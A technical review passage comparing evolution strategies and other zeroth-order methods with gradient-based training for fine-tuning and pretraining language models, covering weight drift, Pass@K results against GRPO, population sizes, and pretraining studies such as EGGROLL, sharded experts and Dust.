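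The studies also differ in how far the weights drifted. The August study used a learning rate of 0.00025 and about 230 updates, so a typical weight drifted by about 0.0007. If Abdi and colleagues used the learning rate that Qiu and colleagues recommend, their 500 updates produced a drift of about 0.002, three times as much. In the table above, a drift of 0.0014 did little harm and one of 0.0027 did considerable harm. The two studies are therefore compatible if forgetting depends mainly on drift, but nobody has tested this by varying drift alone across these tasks.

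If drift is the cause, more computation can reduce it. Progress on the task grows with the learning rate times the number of updates, while drift grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of updates. Halving the learning rate and doubling the updates should therefore give the same progress with about 30% less drift, using twice the computation. Quadrupling the population should halve the drift, using four times the computation.

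### One attempt or many

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. It matters when a program can check answers, as in coding, because the user can keep trying. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 70% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, for an average accuracy of 37.5%. With 32 attempts, it solves the easy problem almost certainly and the hard one 81% of the time, so its average Pass@32 is 90%. If training raises the easy problem to 90% but lowers the hard one to zero, accuracy rises to 45% and Pass@32 falls to 50%.

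Reinforcement learning can have this effect on language models because it reinforces the answers that already succeed most often. The August study compared a reinforcement learning method, GRPO, using 8 answers per problem, with an evolution strategy using 32 perturbations, at equal computation. The averages below cover six tasks for the first three models and four sets of competition problems for the last.

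| Model | Pass@1: original | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: evolution strategy | Pass@32: original | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

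GRPO always scored higher on a single attempt, and the evolution strategy always scored higher on 32 attempts. The differences were mostly 1 to 3 points, and on single attempts the 7-billion-weight model did slightly worse after training with the evolution strategy than with no training. Using the two methods in turn gave some of the benefits of each. The last model reached 52.3% on single attempts and 79.2% on 32 when it was trained with the evolution strategy for the first half and GRPO for the second.

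Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning usually scored higher when models had one attempt per problem, the two methods were level at two attempts, and the evolution strategy scored higher with more than two. Some of these researchers also wrote the paper by Qiu and colleagues, but the August study came from a different group.

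A method that learned very little would also keep the original model's variety, so Hayes and colleagues checked what each method had gained and lost. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-weight model trained with the evolution strategy solved 84 problems that the original had got wrong and failed 24 that the original had got right. For Oat-Zero, the figures were 52 and 106. In more than a quarter of Oat-Zero's failures, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so further attempts would not have helped. The model trained with the evolution strategy gave more varied wrong answers. It also did better when the final answer was chosen by majority vote among its own answers, which does not require a way to check them.

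### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

With σ = 0.001 and 3 billion weights, a typical perturbed copy lies σ√d, or about 55, from the centre. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the average update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow. Qiu and colleagues used the same σ for models with half a billion to 8 billion weights, and at 3 billion weights it is 55 times 1/√d. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that their updates approximate the gradient.

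The reward also makes a very small σ unsuitable. When a model always picks its most likely token, a tiny change to the weights usually changes no answers but occasionally flips one, so accuracy changes in steps. The noise has to be large enough to smooth out these steps. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, measured accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles along a random direction through a 7-billion-weight model and found jagged variation at scales much finer than σ. Training with σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025 worked much worse than with 0.001.

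Thirty tests may be enough to find a useful direction among billions because useful directions are common, as Gan and Isola (2026) propose in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to pretrained models and measured how often it improved performance on a new task. The share of helpful changes rose with the size of the model. They argue that good solutions are so rare around a small model that finding one takes a method such as gradient descent, while a large pretrained model has many nearby.

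They tested the idea with a method called RandOpt, which makes 5,000 copies of the model with randomly changed weights, keeps the best few and has them vote on each answer. The copies are not updated further. On Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter model, RandOpt was competitive with GRPO and with an evolution strategy, even when those methods could also vote over several attempts. Choosing one model out of 5,000 supplies only about 12 bits of information, so pretraining must already have put nearly everything the task requires into the weights or close to them. RandOpt's training is simple, but answering questions takes more computation because each chosen model must answer every question.

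In a related trend, the August study found that shrinking the population hurt larger models less. After 300 updates on GSM8K, using 16 perturbations instead of 64 lowered the average training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.005 for one with 1.5 billion and 0.003 for one with 3 billion. The larger models already had rewards of 0.84 to 0.90, which left less room for a difference. Still, the trend runs against the expectation that models with more weights need more perturbations.

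A thicket of better models cannot be the whole explanation, because an evolution strategy keeps improving a model after the thicket has gone. Dailey and colleagues trained models on Countdown and Sudoku with 30 perturbations and compared each perturbed copy with the unperturbed parent model. Early in training, many copies beat the parent. Partway through, every copy became worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving for hundreds of updates.

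There are three reasons for this. In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes with the same σ all have almost the same length, so a reward that curves downwards in many directions lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Standardising the scores removes this shared drop and leaves the differences between copies, which depend on whether each one moved up or down the slope. Finally, averaging 30 noise patterns gives a much shorter step than any one of them. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues, the update is about a tenth as long as a perturbation, so the drop from curvature, which grows with the square of the distance, is about 120 times smaller.

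Suppose the perturbed copies score 12 points below the parent on average, and the slope of the reward spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 30 copies then scores about 2 points above the average copy, which is still 10 points below the parent. The averaged update gains about 0.5 points from the slope, because the learning rate is half of σ, and loses 0.1 points to curvature, so the parent improves by about 0.4 points. Noise in the rewards would make the gain smaller.

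Dailey and colleagues tested parts of this account separately. They perturbed saved models in the same 300 directions at several noise scales, and most of the directions that did relatively well at small scales also did so at large ones. They also moved the parent only along the best of the 30 directions, by the length of a normal update. The model learned, but more slowly than with the weighted average, so the other 29 tests provide useful information.

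The same analysis explains why a larger population stops helping. Adding perturbations reduces the penalty for curvature but does not change the expected gain from the slope, so it has little benefit once that penalty is small. On Sudoku, the improvement per update levelled off at around 30 perturbations. An update is still estimated to move a 7-billion-weight model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

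A model can tolerate this only if most directions in weight space hardly matter, as in the effective dimension argument. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liang and colleagues argue that only a small number of directions have much curvature during fine-tuning. Some of the evidence comes from Hoy and colleagues, who tracked how far the weights moved over 500 updates. In a direction with strong curvature, the reward pulls the weights back and the distance levels off. If every direction were flat, the squared distance would grow linearly at a rate they could calculate in advance. It did grow linearly, at 96% of the calculated rate for one model and 102% for another. They also interpolated between the weights of the models trained by GRPO and by the evolution strategy, and accuracy never dropped sharply, although the two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles.

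This test would miss curvature too weak to pull a weight back noticeably within 500 updates. Weak curvature over billions of directions can still add up to a large total, and the fact that every copy scored worse than its parent suggests that it does. Also, the flatness was found in pretrained models, so it is weak evidence about training from random weights.

The August study also tested which changes matter by undoing the smallest ones an evolution strategy had made. Accuracy on the trained task stayed roughly stable until only a small fraction of the changes were left. The largest changes were mostly in the attention layers and in normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. Rounding may explain part of this pattern. The largest change in one model was exactly 1/64, which is the gap between neighbouring numbers from 2 to 4 in a common 16-bit format. Weights of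 that size can only stay the same or change by at least 1/64.

Gu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in *HYPER-ES*. They regard searching all the weights as unstable because random directions align so poorly with the useful one, so they searched only over ways of mixing updates from GRPO. They are right about the poor alignment, and every account above accepts it, but the accounts disagree about how much harm the irrelevant movement does. Two results support their concern. In the August study, a model with half a billion weights got steadily worse with 8 perturbations, its average reward falling from 0.48 after 100 updates to 0.44 after 300. Hoy and colleagues also found that forgetting built up when they trained on several tasks in a row. But Qiu and colleagues trained seven models for 500 updates in the full space with one group of settings, and all of them improved. Full-space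 search therefore seems to work for a single task on a large pretrained model, and to become risky when the model is small or the run is long. A smaller search space limits the drift, but in *HYPER-ES* gradient descent has to supply the directions first.

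## Pretraining language models without a backward pass

Fine-tuning starts from weights that gradient descent has already trained. Useful changes are common around a large pretrained model, and most directions in weight space do little harm, so testing 30 random changes can be enough to improve it. Pretraining starts from random weights, where neither condition is likely to hold. Every weight has to be learned, and no layer can rely on the others, because the first layers pass on scrambled signals and the last layers cannot yet use better ones.

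### Early attempts

DeepZero, which Aochuan Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, trained image networks from scratch without using random directions. According to Ma and colleagues, it measures the slopes of individual weights, as finite differences do, and uses pruning (removing weights that matter little) to choose which ones to measure. This makes each measured slope nearly exact, but the number of forward passes still grows with the size of the network. If pruning let it skip 90% of the weights, a network with 300,000 weights would need about 30,000 forward passes per update, and a language model with 355 million weights about 35 million.

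In *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models* (2025), Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues tried using random directions to train a small language model with 20 million weights. Training made two passes through a text collection and used eight GPUs.

| Method | Final loss | Hours | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 8.02 | 2.5 | 21.2 |
| Two-point estimator, 1 direction per update | diverged | 1.5 | 3.2 |
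| Two-point estimator, 20 directions per update | 8.17 | 30 | 3.3 |

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.4. The two losses in the table are close mainly because neither method reduced the loss much. Allaire and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and left out momentum, which made gradient descent unusually weak.

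Their second experiment bears more directly on the difference between pretraining and fine-tuning. They took the model that gradient descent had trained, froze 98% of its weights, and reset the remaining 400,000 to random values. With enough directions per update, random search then matched gradient descent. Allaire and colleagues suspect that this is why zeroth-order methods work for fine-tuning. But the search had fewer weights to cover and the rest of the network was already trained, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

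*EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) started with a model of a billion weights. It used an evolution strategy with 30 perturbed copies per update and the same noise scale, 0.001, that Qiu and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. The loss fell over 1,000 updates. Each update scored every copy on 5,000 pieces of text, so the run took 150 million forward passes, counting each piece separately. All of the text came from at most 10,000 lines of novels, so the model saw each line hundreds of times. The experiments compared versions of the evolution strategy only with one another, so they show that the loss can fall, but not how the method compares with gradient descent.

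### A direct test at 355 million weights

Ma and colleagues trained a model with 355 million weights from scratch on web text, once with the two-point estimator and once with AdamW, under otherwise identical conditions. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, uses exact gradients and adapts the size of each weight's step to that weight's recent gradients.

AdamW reached a loss below 3.0, while the two-point estimator stalled near 8.5 after the first few thousand steps. At a loss of 8.5, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 4,900, compared with 1 in 20 at a loss of 3.0. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens would give 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 10.8. On a model with 770 million weights, the two-point estimator reached a loss of 8.01 after 20,000 steps, and AdamW reached 2.84.

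The test gave both methods the same number of steps, but the two-point estimator used less computation per step. Its mirrored pair takes two forward passes, while a step of AdamW takes the equivalent of about three. The estimator also did much worse. By the cosine formula, an estimate with a 20% correlation to the gradient would take about 15 million pairs per step on the smaller model. The result rules out pretraining with a single pair per step, as MeZO uses for fine-tuning, but is weaker evidence about methods that use very large populations.

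Ma and colleagues also tested a method that mixes random estimates into the exact gradient. This method finished at 3.37 on the larger model, worse than the exact gradient alone.

### Using idle hardware to measure curvature

Companies that serve language models to users buy enough GPUs for the busiest hours, so many stand idle at other times. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of tens of thousands of computing clusters that found an average GPU utilisation of 5%. Many of these GPUs have too little memory for ordinary training. Running a model with 1.5 billion weights took at most 8.5 gigabytes of memory, and training it took about eight times as much.

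Ma and colleagues propose using such GPUs to measure curvature, while a training machine continues to compute exact gradients. One step goes as follows.

1. The training machine sends the current weights to the idle GPUs and starts computing the exact gradient.
2. The idle GPUs draw 512 random directions and measure the loss on both sides of each, which takes 1,024 forward passes. They score the model on next tokens drawn from its own predictions, because the squared gradient of that loss is an estimate of the curvature.
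3. They multiply each direction by its measured slope, average the results and square each entry. This gives one curvature estimate per weight.
4. The training machine divides each weight's step by a running average of its estimated curvature and caps the result.

Weights with strong curvature therefore take smaller steps than weights with weak curvature. The curvature estimates are very noisy, but as long as they are positive, they affect only the length of a weight's step, not its sign. On average, the noise from the random directions adds the same amount to every weight's estimate, which makes strong curvature harder to distinguish from weak curvature.

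On a model with 770 million weights, AdamW took 7.53 hours to reach its final loss of 2.84. The method reached that loss in 3.98 hours and ended at 2.70. An existing optimiser that computes the same kind of curvature by backpropagation ended at 2.69 but took longer, because the training machine had to do the extra computation itself.

These times leave out the work of the idle GPUs. In a second test, Ma and colleagues used four GPUs for training and, at the same time, four others for curvature. This run reached a loss of 2.81 in less than half the time AdamW needed on four GPUs, but it used twice as many GPUs, so the total GPU time was similar. AdamW might have done about as well on all eight GPUs if the extra four had been able to train. The method is useful when the extra GPUs are free and cannot run a backward pass.

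### A million perturbations of an integer network

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether a large enough population makes pretraining possible. They trained their integer-only recurrent network, which has about 4.9 million weights, to predict text one character at a time. EGGROLL's low-rank noise let a single GPU test more than a million perturbed copies per update.

Integer weights need a different update rule because they cannot change by a fraction of a unit. The program adds up the noise patterns, each multiplied by +1, 0 or −1 according to which member of the mirrored pair did better. A weight moves up or down by one unit if its total exceeds a threshold, and otherwise stays the same. Weights range from −127 to 127, so one unit is a fairly large change.

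Every update used 16 sequences of text, regardless of population size, and the program updated the weights after every 100 characters. The smallest population, two copies, did much worse than the larger ones. The largest, 1,048,576 copies, reached the best test loss, 3.40 bits per byte. (One bit is 0.69 nats, the unit used above.) A transformer with the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on 16 sequences per step, reached 3.58.

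The comparison shows that a zeroth-order method can get more out of a small batch of text by testing many more perturbations on it. Sarkar and colleagues present it in this way, as evidence that extra computation can help when data is limited. It is much weaker evidence that EGGROLL trains language models better than backpropagation does:

- The baseline used plain stochastic gradient descent, while engineers normally train transformers with AdamW or something similar.
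- The two networks had different designs and number formats, so the difference in loss does not isolate the training method.
- Gradient descent used only about 1/180 of the GPU-hours and had no way to spend more, because the batch size was fixed.

The factor of 180 in GPU-hours may understate the difference in computation. Each update of the largest run processed about 105 million characters (about 1.05 million copies times 100 characters). If the transformer also read 100 characters from each of its 16 sequences, it processed 1,600 characters forwards and backwards, which takes about as much computation as processing 4,800 forwards only. The ratio per update would then be about 22,000. The ratio of GPU-hours is probably so much lower because a GPU handles such a small batch inefficiently.

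### Splitting the network

Another way to reduce the noise is to split the network into parts that do not share a loss. In *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) trained several small recurrent networks, called experts, on different clusters of similar documents. At inference, a fixed rule picks the experts whose clusters best match the text, and the model averages their predictions.

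The noise in a random gradient estimate grows with the number of weights that share a loss, so giving each of N experts its own loss reduces the relative squared error by a factor of N. Testing all the experts takes about as much computation as testing one network of the same total size. In an experiment with four experts, separate losses reduced the error by a factor of 4.02 compared with adding the four losses together, and the test loss after 1,000 updates was 0.035 nats per byte lower.

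The method is not entirely zeroth-order, because Chaubard and colleagues first trained one small network briefly, computing the exact gradient for its output layer. This takes no backward pass through the rest of the network, since a forward pass already provides the signals entering the output layer and the errors at its outputs. They then froze the output layer and started every expert from a copy of the trained network.

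They compared models with a total of about 8.4 million weights after about 150 GPU-hours of training on educational web pages.

| Method | Test loss (nats per byte) |
|---|---|
| Two experts, 64 directions per update | 1.76 |
| One network, 64 directions | 2.00 |
| One network, 256 directions | 2.11 |
| One network, 1,024 directions | 2.00 |
| EGGROLL (their own implementation) | 2.21 |

Using 16 times as many directions on the single network did not help, because the budget then allowed fewer updates. This is the same trade-off as on the round bowl.

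Less noise explains only part of the advantage of two experts. They also completed 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour as a single network spread over four GPUs, partly because they did not have to communicate. At equal numbers of updates, the two experts had a loss of 1.87 and the single network had a loss of 2.00, so about half of the gap comes from better or different updates and the rest from speed. Chaubard and colleagues also compared the two designs with a much smaller budget, tuning both over three random seeds. Two experts had the lower loss every time, but by only 0.04 on average.

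The gain from separate losses also faded. After 4 million updates, another 10,000 updates improved the test loss by only 0.00024 with separate losses and worsened it by 0.00007 with summed losses. Splitting the model further also means that each expert sees less text and cannot learn from the others. A model split into 256 experts reached a loss of 1.68, slightly better than the 1.71 of eight experts, but took about 60 times as much computation.

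### Dust

Weight perturbation gives each copy of the network one noise pattern for a whole sequence of text. *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), a report Q Labs published in October, instead applied node perturbation to transformers, with separate noise at every token.

Dust rewards each noise pattern by how much it lowered the loss, then estimates the gradient by averaging the patterns, weighted by their rewards. Each token therefore acts as a member of the population. A batch of 1,000 texts with 1,000 tokens each provides a million members in one forward pass, while EGGROLL, with one noise pattern per text, would get 1,000. Dahal and colleagues call this a virtual population because the computer never builds a separate network for each member.

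Two problems make this harder in a transformer than in a simple dense network. The first is deciding which losses to use for each noise pattern. Attention passes information from each token to later ones, so noise at the fifth token can change the predictions at every later token. Scoring the noise only by the fifth token's own prediction misses these effects, but adding up all the later losses also includes the effects of noise at the later tokens. Dust handles this by using different token-level rewards for different types of layer.

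The second problem is that layers interfere with each other when node perturbation trains any deep network. Dahal and colleagues list avoiding this interference among the main ingredients of the method.

They report four main results:

- With large populations, and therefore much more computation, Dust came close to backpropagation and in several settings did better.
- A model with 243 million weights outperformed one 120 times smaller at most population sizes.
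- The estimated gradients aligned better with the exact ones as the population grew, and stayed well aligned in tests with up to a billion tokens.
- With a million tokens or more, Dust was about 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a version of EGGROLL for transformers.

The second result does not necessarily contradict the argument that random search gets harder as networks grow. Node perturbation draws noise for each neuron rather than each weight. If the larger model is mainly wider, 120 times as many weights means only about 11 times as many neurons per layer, and so about 11 times as many random values per token. Larger models also tend to reach a lower loss when trained with backpropagation. A larger model can therefore reach a lower loss with Dust even if its gradient estimates are noisier, so comparing final losses does not show which model has the better estimates.

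For the fourth result, Dahal and colleagues extrapolated EGGROLL's performance to populations beyond those they ran. The size of the factor is plausible in theory. In the linear network that Werfel and colleagues analysed, node perturbation learned faster than weight perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs, which would be about 1,000 for a layer of that width. But a transformer breaks several assumptions of that analysis, so the agreement is only rough support for the claim.

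It is less clear why Dust should ever beat backpropagation. Dahal and colleagues argue that general methods based on search tend to win once enough computation is available, citing AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing itself and eventually overtook a version that had started from human games. But if Dust's estimates approach the exact gradient as the population grows, its results should approach those of backpropagation, not pass them. Any advantage would have to come from the remaining difference between the estimates and the exact gradient, such as the blurring effect of the noise, or from a baseline that was not optimally tuned.

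Sadhika Malladi, first author of the MeZO paper, raised two objections. The first is that a model with a validation loss near 5 has had very little pretraining. If the loss is in nats per token, as in the tests of Ma and colleagues, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 150, whereas the AdamW runs in those tests reached about 1 in 20. If Dust matches a backpropagation run at this loss, that run must also be at an early stage of learning. This is probably the easiest part of training for a noisy method, because the gradient is large and many rough updates help.

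Malladi's second objection is that the plots should show training steps or GPU-hours instead of tokens. Counting tokens hides how much computation each one takes, which matters when one method gets its advantage from extra computation. A plot against GPU-hours would show whether Dust is a practical alternative or a demonstration that its gradient estimates work.

### Comparing the runs

Some of these studies measured loss per token and others per byte. The table gives all losses in nats per byte. The values for Ma, Allaire and Dahal and their colleagues are approximate because they are converted from loss per token by dividing by the average number of bytes in a token, about four in English text.

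| Run | Weights | Text used | Computation | Loss | Loss with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaire and colleagues, 20 directions | 20 million | Two passes through one collection | 12 times the GPU-hours of gradient descent | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, two-point estimator | 770 million | 10.5 billion tokens | About two-thirds of AdamW's | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, largest population | 4.9 million | 16 sequences per update | About 180 times the GPU-hours of gradient descent | 2.36 | 2.48 |
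| Chaubard and colleagues, two experts | 8.4 million | Drawn from 100 billion bytes | 150 GPU-hours | 1.76 | |
| Dahal and colleagues, Dust | Up to 243 million | Populations of up to 1 billion tokens | Much more than backpropagation | about 1.25 | Similar at large populations |

The runs used different text, and Chaubard and colleagues warn that such losses do not provide a common ranking, but the differences are large enough to be informative. Dust has the lowest loss of the zeroth-order runs, even on Malladi's unfavourable reading. AdamW reached a much lower loss, about 0.7, on a model only three times the size of the largest Dust model.

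The runs that came close to gradient descent or beat it were compared with baselines that had learned little. The only zeroth-order run with a well-trained baseline, by Ma and colleagues, fell far behind, though it also used the least computation per step. The most useful missing experiment would train a model with Dust or a large EGGROLL population until it matched an AdamW baseline with a loss below 3 per token, and count the GPU-hours for both.
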